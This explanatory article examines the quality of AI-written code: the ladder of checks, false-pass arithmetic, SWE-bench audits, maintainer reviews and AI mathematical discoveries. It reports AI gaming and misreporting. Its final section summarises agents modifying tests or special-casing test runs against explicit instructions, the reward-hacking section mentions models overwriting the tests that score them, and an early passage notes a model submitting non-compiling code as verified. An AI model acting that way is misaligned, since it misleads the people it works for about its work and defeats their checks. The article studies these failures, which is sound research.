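# AI-assisted coding: the evidence on code quality and on original discoveries

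## The two questions, and what counts as a good program or a discovery

AI-assisted coding is the use of language models to write, change and test software. People ask whether the software is any good, and whether such systems ever produce anything new. Two findings from 2026 seem to give different answers to these questions. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave 450 programming tasks to six leading models. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of each model's programs worked, but even the best model wrote code that both worked and withstood attack for only 25.1% of the tasks. In November, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). This exponent describes how fast the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers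 must grow with their size.

Both findings can be true because programs and proofs have to meet different standards. A program has to work well on whatever input it receives, and people have to maintain it for years, while a proof has to establish one statement.

### From completing lines to finishing tasks

GitHub, the site where a large share of the world's programmers keep their code, released a preview of Copilot in 2021. Copilot ran inside the editor and suggested the next line or few lines, which the programmer could accept with a keystroke or ignore. In principle, a programmer read every suggestion before it entered the program. Chat assistants came next and wrote whole functions on request. In the first half of 2025, coding agents came into wide use. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a software task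 done. The person describes the task at the start and may not look at the work until the end.

In one run from the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a missing component of a Java application, which imports settings from an archive. The model read the specification and eleven other files, then wrote 207 lines of code. When the usual build tool could not reach the network, it compiled the project another way. It then wrote its own tests, corrected a mistake they exposed, and submitted the code. The run took about 19 minutes, with no human involved.

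Agents now draft a large share of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The people responsible for the codebase, called maintainers, review each pull request and then merge or reject it. According to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. The number of agent drafts grew about sixfold in those six months, much faster than their share did, so the total number of pull requests must have more than doubled. The figures count first drafts, so they don't measure how much of each draft a person rewrote. They also exclude the older line-by-line completions, which leave no trace in a project's records.

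### The ladder of checks

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a program. Checks differ enormously in what they catch, and most disagreement about the quality of AI-written code comes down to which check the speaker has in mind. A small example helps. A ZIP archive is one file that holds many others, each stored with its name. A function that unpacks an archive into a folder needs little more than this:

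```
for entry in archive:
    path = join(folder, entry.name)
    write(path, entry.contents)
```

The function works on every archive that an ordinary person would make. But whoever makes an archive chooses the names inside it, and in a file path two dots mean "go up one folder". If the function unpacks into `/home/ana/unpacked` and an entry is named `../.profile`, the file lands in Ana's home folder, where the system may run it at the next login. *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, a page by the security company Snyk, traces the flaw to a single line of code that joins the folder and the name without checking the name. Programmers made this mistake long before language models did. Java's standard ZIP library does not check the names either, and Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal* warns that many libraries for unpacking archives are vulnerable.

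The lowest standard for a program is that it compiles. A compiler translates source code into something a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language or calls functions that do not exist. The unpacking function compiles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the same import component as Kimi-K3, but its code does not compile because it calls a method that Java's ZIP library does not have. When its build failed because there was no network connection, the model reread its own file instead and submitted the work as verified.

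Passing visible tests is the next higher standard. A functional test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks that it behaves as expected. Here a test might pack three files, unpack them and compare the copies with the originals, and the function would pass again. Whoever writes both the code and its tests tends to miss the same problems in both. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for its importer, which passed them all, but none of the checks tried a malicious archive.

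A hidden test is one that the author of the code, human or AI, cannot see while writing it. Hidden tests are much stronger than visible ones because the author cannot fit the code to known answers, but they don't necessarily cover more cases. If the hidden tests also contain only ordinary archives, the unpacking function still passes, and Kimi-K3's importer did pass all 14 of its hidden functional tests.

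It then failed all four of the hidden security tests. Its flaw was a different one. The importer would create any kind of object named in a text inside the archive. In a security test, the tester attacks a program and observes what happens. For the unpacking function, the tester supplies an archive with an entry called `../outside.txt` and checks whether a file has appeared where none should be. This is the first kind of test that the function fails. The failure exposes a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do what it should not.

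Static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code for likely bugs, weaknesses and needless complexity, can catch the same flaw without running the program. GitHub documents a rule for this case in its analysis tool CodeQL and recommends checking that the path does not contain two dots. Android advises verifying that the final path lies inside the destination folder. These repairs are not equivalent, because Python's standard function for joining paths discards the folder if the entry's name begins with a slash. An entry called `/etc/passwd` therefore escapes the folder without containing any dots. A program repaired by the dots rule alone would be a false pass, meaning a program that a check accepts although it is wrong by the standard that matters.

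A maintainer then reviews the code, and one who has met this flaw before will see it in seconds. A reviewer may also object to things the tests don't check, such as adding a second unpacking function when the project already has one. But reviewers have limited attention. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software work at 718 companies as they took up AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Worse drafts would explain these changes, but larger drafts, or drafts that nobody on the team had thought through before review, would also partly explain them.

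Use over time is a slower and less systematic check than any of these. The function might run for years without trouble because nobody sends it a malicious archive. Meanwhile, another programmer might copy the loop to support a second archive format, and copy the flaw along with it.

The top rung is formal proof. The programmer states a property of the program as a theorem, and a proof checker such as Lean, which is also a programming language, accepts the theorem only if every logical step follows. The proof then holds for every input the theorem covers, including those nobody thought to test. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents built and proved. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data below a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The post's author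 had an AI agent test the library with more than 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. The agent found no memory flaws in the proved code, but it found that a 156-byte archive labelled as holding exabytes of data crashed the program, because no theorems covered the part that reads archive headers. It also found a memory flaw in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

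That theorem about compression doesn't cover where files are written. To rule out the flaw in the unpacking function, someone has to state the further claim that, for every archive, every path the function writes to lies inside the folder. The ladder is also not a strict ranking, because a proved program can still be unreadable. A reviewer would notice this, but Lean doesn't check readability.

### Correctness, security and maintainability

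A program is correct if it does what its specification requires on every input the specification covers. It is secure if no attacker can make it do what it should not. Its maintainability is how easily later authors can understand, fix and extend it without breaking it.

Security becomes part of correctness if the specification includes "never write outside the folder", and people who prove programs correct more or less do this. But someone who asks for an unpacking function usually asks only for the files to come out. To match such requests, Wu and colleagues wrote specifications that describe what the software has to do and never mention security. Under such a specification, the three-line function is correct but insecure.

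A program can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose someone spreads the unpacking loop over six hundred lines, with a near-copy for every file type and no check on names. The program unpacks ordinary archives without error, but it is neither secure nor maintainable. Security alone is even easier to achieve, since a program that refuses every archive lets no attacker in, however tangled its code. A submission that implements nothing passes all the benchmark's security tests, so the benchmark counts a success only if a program passes the functional tests too. A short, well-named and well-documented version that skips the last file in every archive and doesn't check names is neither correct nor secure, but it is maintainable, because a competent programmer could repair it in an afternoon.

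Maintainability is the hardest to measure. Running a program partly tests its correctness and security, but whether later programmers can work with the code becomes clear only when they try. Static analysis provides proxies, such as counts of duplicated lines or nested branches, but these are at best loosely related to maintainability.

### What counts as a discovery

A discovery is a result that is correct, not previously known to anyone, and valuable to experts in its field. The product of two particular forty-digit numbers is very likely new, and a computer can calculate it correctly, but it has no value to experts. A model that works out a fast method already published in a 1970s journal has found something correct and valuable but not new, even if the people using the model had never heard of it. A result can also look new and important but be wrong. Maier notes that in October 2026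 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error.

Value here means value to experts, which need not be practical. The matrix multiplication result has this kind of value, though it will not speed up any computer, because it concerns how the number of operations grows as tables become arbitrarily large. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, wrote in the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P ≠ NP, the field's most famous open problem.

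Different kinds of discovery also need different evidence. Whoever discovers a new algorithm has to show that it always gives the right answer and how much computation it needs. OpenAI's earlier proof, from October, that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4 led to a new algorithm, which *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out. Another kind of discovery is a better number for a known problem, which improves a record without changing the question. The best known exponent fell from about 2.81 in 1969 to about 2.371 in 2024 through successive refinements of method, so a better number and a new algorithm often arrive together.

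A new theorem settles whether a statement is true. One example is the November proof that no method can beat 9/4, which doesn't provide a program to run. Another came in May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed that question in 1946. The last kind of discovery is an empirical finding, a claim about how something in the world behaves, supported by data. Chen and Stratton's result about review times is an example made by people. A proof checker can't certify such a finding, because the world could have been different.

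"Discoveries or superficial code" is not a strict choice. A clumsy, insecure program may find a better arrangement of points, and anyone can then verify the arrangement without reading the program. Conversely, most of lean-zip's code is unusually solid, but it implements a compression format from the 1990s. Poor code does undermine some discoveries. For example, a bug in a data analysis script can produce a false empirical finding. In each case, it matters how much of what people care about has been checked. A Lean proof verifies a theorem's statement, which contains nearly everything that matters about the theorem. Tests for an unpacking function may cover only a small part of what can go wrong with it.

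The phrase "AI coding" also covers systems that deserve credit for different things. A coding assistant or agent writes software that somebody asked for. An evolutionary coding agent is a search system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator, a program that gives each candidate solution a numerical score, selects which ones to build on. Much of the credit for its results may belong to whoever wrote the evaluator, since that person decided what counts as better. A general reasoning model may produce a proof without writing any software. The same language model can be part of all three systems, but each system needs to be judged separately. For example, a reasoning model's proof is weak evidence that a coding agent will check the names in an archive, and the agent's failure to check them is no evidence against the proof.

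People also contribute in smaller ways. OpenAI described how it produced its answers to First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians posed as a test for AI. The company ran exchanges between its model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts to present. A correct answer obtained this way is still correct, but the model shares the credit with ChatGPT and the people who chose the answer, and the model's success rate on its own may well be lower.

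## Theory: what passing a check proves

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications during its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, so programmers have to reason about its internal structure.

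That rules out certainty from testing. A passed test is still evidence, though, and some simple arithmetic shows how much.

### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same mix. The program passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Setting the probability of a clean run to 5% and solving for p gives

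p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a program passes all 11 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 24%. A program that gets nearly a quarter of its inputs wrong would still pass all 11 tests one time in twenty. The method is old, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes its use in mechanical and electrical engineering.

The bound shrinks slowly, roughly as 3/n. MBPP, a widely used set of simple Python exercises, has 3.1 tests per exercise on average, and an extended version, MBPP+, has 105.4 (Zhang, 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*). Three tests give a bound of 63%, and 105 give 2.8%. Getting the bound below one failure in 10,000 inputs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during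 a ten-hour mission. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies in parallel for 114 years, to expect a single failure.

The calculation holds only if the tester draws inputs with the same probabilities as real use, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls the operational profile. Few test suites for ordinary code meet this condition, since programmers usually choose their tests by hand. A targeted test can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find a bug. In an example from *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a tester needs 458 runs to be 99% sure of seeing a bug that appears in 1% of them, but only 13 if a targeted test raises the rate to 30%. But hand-picked tests can also make bugs harder to find if they miss the same cases as the code. The 24% is best read as a measure of how little 11 tests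 establish by themselves.

The premise fails for security, because an attacker chooses the inputs. If a tester draws a million archives of the kind ordinary users make, the unpacking function described earlier will handle them all, and the bound on its failure rate falls to about three in a million. That bound holds for ordinary users, but an attacker who sends an archive containing `../.profile` succeeds on the first attempt. Security tests help only against attacks that somebody has thought of.

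### How many of the accepted programs are right

The bound describes a single program and takes no account of how good such programs usually are. That matters once a model writes many candidates and a check decides which to keep. Let c be the share of candidates that are correct, and let f be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong candidates that the check accepts. Assume that correct programs always pass. The accepted programs then consist of all the correct ones, a share c of the candidates, and a fraction f of the wrong ones, which adds (1 − c)f. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

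c / (c + (1 − c)f)

Suppose a check passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%). If half of 1,000 candidates are correct, 500 correct programs and 25 wrong ones pass, so about 95% of the accepted programs are correct. On a harder problem, where only 1% of candidates are correct, 10 correct programs and about 50 wrong ones pass. Only about 17% of the accepted programs are then correct, although the check is the same.

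| Share of candidates that are correct | f = 5% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 91% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% | 100% |

Most accepted programs are wrong whenever f is larger than c/(1 − c), which is close to c when c is small. A problem is hard for a model when c is small, so most passes on hard problems are false unless the check improves as fast as the problems get harder. Test suites may well get worse instead. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, expect test coverage to decline as programming problems get harder.

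### When the check makes no mistakes

If f = 0, the second term of the formula disappears and every accepted answer is right, however small c is. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is correct and a model makes 100,000 independent tries. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. On average, ten tries are correct, and the check accepts exactly those. With f = 5%, the check would also accept about 5,000 wrong answers, and someone would have to go through all the accepted answers to find the correct ones.

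This is why large-scale search can find very rare results when the check is exact, even if the model is almost always wrong. A proof checker is the standard example. Rejecting some correct answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the search can produce more candidates. But each check must take little compute, and c must be large enough for the search to find a correct candidate in the number of tries it can run. If one candidate in a trillion is correct, 100,000 tries will almost certainly find nothing.

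### Trying again until something passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined whether a weak model could match a strong one, as many then hoped, by retrying until its code passed the tests. They had models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and accepted those that passed the original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to judge which accepted programs were correct. Retrying raises the chance that some program passes, but it can't raise the share of passing programs that are correct, so accuracy can't exceed that share however many retries are allowed. For several weak models, this limit was below the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, on a single try. These models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on which models are used.

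Retrying can even do more harm than good if wrong answers are harmful. Suppose a wrong program does k times as much harm as a right one does good. Submitting an accepted program is then worthwhile only if more than k/(k + 1) of such programs are right, which for k = 4 means 80%. In simulations with k = 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that stopping after at most five tries was best for all four models they compared, even when computation was free. This happens because c differs between problems. A model solves the easy ones in the first few tries, and on the hard ones that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

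Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extended the ceiling to an exact formula for any number of tries. Write s for the share of all candidates that pass, here c + (1 − c)f. If a system makes N independent tries at a problem and submits one of the accepted programs at random, the submitted program is correct with probability

(c/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With c = 1% and f = 5%, ten tries give 7.7%, close to the 9.6% from a perfect check. A hundred tries give 16.8%, compared with 63% from a perfect check, and further tries add almost nothing. A trial with few tries can therefore make a leaky check look nearly as good as a perfect one.

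Iyengar also found that f rises with the strength of the model. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often, because the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on c as well as f. If, for example, the weak model is right on 10% of its tries and the strong one on 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, despite the strong model's higher f.

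All these calculations treat tries as independent, which is rarely true. In Iyengar's data, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would find a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than one might expect, because it tended to fail on the same problems. The same caution applies to the 100,000-try search. An average success rate of 1 in 10,000 across many problems could mean that the model always solves one problem in 10,000 and never solves the rest.

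Different checks can also make the same mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight language models acting as judges, so a majority vote would accept them too. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written versions of a program in life-critical systems, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently.

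### When the check becomes the target

The rate f, held fixed so far, is an average over the wrong programs that a particular model tends to write, so it changes when those programs change. Suppose that 5% of a model's wrong programs pass every time and the other 95% never do. With c = 1%, accepted programs are right 17% of the time, as before. If the model is then trained to imitate the programs that passed, and the training works perfectly, everything it writes will pass and 17% of it will be correct, up from 1%. But f will have risen from 5% to 100%, so the check no longer separates the model's right programs from its wrong ones, and another round of the same training would not improve the model further.

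This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025). Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and Marilyn Strathern later popularised a more general version (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025).

Selection alone can have a similar effect if the check gives scores and a system keeps the highest-scoring candidate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for common ways of selecting, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. In the harmful case, it first improves and then gets worse. If very large errors in the score are more common than very large differences in real quality, the top-scoring candidates will mostly be ones that scored highly because of errors.

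Training goes further, because it changes what the model produces in the first place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several tries at a problem, the check scores each one, and the training procedure makes the tries that passed more likely. Rad and colleagues modelled this with an equation for p, here the share of the model's answers that are wrong:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

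Here η is the speed of learning, σ is the spread of the scores, and J is the rate at which the check accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and errors in the check only slow this down. If J is negative, p rises towards one. When correct programs always pass, J equals 1 − f, so p still falls towards zero, though slowly, even if the check accepts 90% of wrong programs. In experiments that trained a small model to write Python with random errors added to the test results, the model switched from learning to unlearning at J = 0, as the equation predicts. As with search, there is a limit: p does not change at p = 1, so a model that never produces a correct answer cannot learn to.

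Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, dispute how far this optimism applies to real checks. The theory treats false passes as random, whereas a real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, and a model can learn to write that program. They trained models to add and subtract decimals and built specific faults into the check. When the check accepted any answer within a set margin of the right one, f climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50 and true accuracy stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though f started lower. The stall is consistent with the equation, since J is close to 0 when f is close to 1, but nobody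 could have predicted it from the value of f before training.

These faults were planted, and Zhang found much milder effects from faults that occur naturally in MBPP. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 exercises, scoring one with the original tests and the other with the extra tests of MBPP+. The share of false passes did not grow over 400 training steps. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.4 percentage points, but on exercises held back from training the two copies ended only 0.2 points apart. About half of the supposed false passes were wrong programs, and most of the rest came from faults in the extra tests or unclear exercises.

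In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of such errors and reconcile most of the conflicting results. They argue that the most important factor is whether the model can find an error and reproduce it, and that the error's initial frequency matters less. Zhang's results fit this account, since the largest group of false passes consisted of 55 different wrong programs with no common trick to learn, whereas writing "python" works on every problem. In some of the studies, models learned to overwrite the tests that scored them. It is uncertain how well the pattern holds for the leading systems, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models were large.

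Even an exact check such as a proof checker has f = 0 only for the statement it receives, so someone has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. A large search makes a faulty statement more dangerous, because if a loophole makes the statement easy to prove, the search will probably find it first.

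## Experiments on correctness: grading test-passing code again

Researchers estimate a test suite's false-pass rate by taking code that passed the tests and grading it again by a stricter standard, because reading the tests alone isn't enough to determine the rate. Most of these experiments use SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark in which models repair real software, or SWE-bench Verified, a smaller selection from it.

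### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or request that someone filed with one of twelve open-source Python projects and that a programmer later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the codebase from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, neither of which the model has seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group already passes on the old code and must still pass, which helps catch patches that break something else. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

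To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept the 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. A score on these 500 mostly measures how well a model makes small repairs to well-known projects. Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) found that reviewers expected about nine in ten tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. The score also depends on the tools and instructions given to the model. A custom set raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

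### Adding stronger tests

A programmer who fixes a bug writes tests for that fix and has little reason to test for all the ways someone else might get it wrong. Researchers first noticed such gaps in the tests for simpler benchmarks. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus gave HumanEval and MBPP, the sets of short Python exercises discussed earlier, up to 80 times as many tests. The MBPP+ tests in Zhang's training experiment come from that project.

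In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that three AI tools had written and that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's entire test suite, whereas the benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer changed. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed tests that the projects already had.

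Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests on which the AI's patch and the human's patch would give different results. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates, but only when a certain setting was off. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the correct error reports along with the false ones. A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so the researchers checked 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that the tools' scores were about six points too high.

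*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for gaps in the tests more systematically. A language model first wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. Because a test can run a faulty line without checking anything that the fault changes, the model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and a new test to catch each one. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. By the stronger standard, this agent was wrong on 37.8% of the tasks. The original tests had accepted its wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks, or about 44% of the tasks it got wrong (the false-pass rate).

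UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, also had a language model write extra tests but did not search for specific gaps. It caught only 105 of the 11,041 patches. A low count of false passes may therefore reflect a weak second check more than correct code.

Some of the stronger tests were also flawed. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Discarding the new tests for those 53 tasks altogether leaves 1,683 rejections, or about 15%, which is the safer figure.

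Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One Django task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted AI patches left out the conversion, and they fail if someone has set the password as a number. A careful programmer would probably handle this case, but the task description, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so a patch that works for every text password arguably meets the request. Most rejected patches had clearer faults. Of the 100 they examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

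Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro, a successor with larger tasks in several programming languages, was much harder for agents at the time, and the best agent solved 45.9% of it. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on Verified. The sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller. Still, the false-pass formula gives the highest share of false passes when tasks are hard and the tests are just as likely to let through wrong code.

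### Asking the maintainers

Automated tests don't cover everything maintainers consider when deciding whether to accept a patch. In an experiment published in March 2026, researchers recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The code came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each pull request, although they may sometimes have guessed. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their reasons. For the main comparison, the researchers counted a patch that had failed the automated tests as rejected.

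The researchers also slipped in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so review is evidently a noisy check too. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The automated score was still 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate on average, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even allowing for the noise, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

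The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and the published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Applying those two rates to the study's averages gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points. The gap could therefore be well below or above the reported 24.2 points, but chance in the human baseline is unlikely to explain all of it.

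Maintainers rejected patches that did not fix the issue, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

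The maintainers also estimated how far each patch had come towards being mergeable, and the researchers repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a pass if it was at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the models' pass rate was still roughly half their pass rate on the tests. This suggests that the models' low scores weren't just due to fussy maintainers.

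The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing, shrinking or unchanged. The slower rise also did not appear in scikit-learn, one of the three projects.

The researchers did not conclude that the models could not write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. The maintainers did not have their projects' usual automated checks, and they might have remembered the real fixes for these old issues. But they agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor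 to supply.

### Tests that reject correct code

All the rechecks described so far lowered the models' scores, but tests also reject patches that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

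In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test file for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description didn't specify. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the benchmark tests all three even though its task description covers only one.

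OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, which it chose because a strong model struggled with them, and did not check the other 362. The 59.4% it found flawed comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set. The year before, Brand and Denain had put the share of flawed tasks at between 5% and 10%. A patch that fails a flawed test may still be wrong. In the maintainer experiment, reviewers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, spread over 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The researchers had not chosen those patches at random, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, but it suggests that correcting for unfair tests would close little of the gap between test scores and merge rates.

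Unfair tests also favor models that have seen the tasks in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which means those tasks were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, but the model's written reasoning mentioned it as part of a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

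OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. In eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the real share may be higher.

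Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, or descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require. Others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers identified thin tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Thin tests could explain most of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorized solutions the rest.

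OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming its models' failures on the benchmark, but anyone can check its public examples. It now favours new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Other researchers have tried to repair the old one. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites a September paper on a version called SWE-Bench Pro Verified.

Tests that are too strict and tests that are too loose distort comparisons between agents, even if their errors cancel out in an average score. This is because different agents benefit from different faults. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, all 30 agents changed rank.

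### Passing the tests without doing the task

The wrong patches described so far could be honest mistakes, but an agent that can see its tests may also get past them deliberately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by taking tasks from existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that the answer is 4, a test might require 5. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore almost certainly put the tests ahead of the instructions.

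On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% when one test expected a wrong answer. When two tests contradicted each other, it passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Some agents changed the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. The rates were much lower on 103 short programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% when one test expected a wrong answer.

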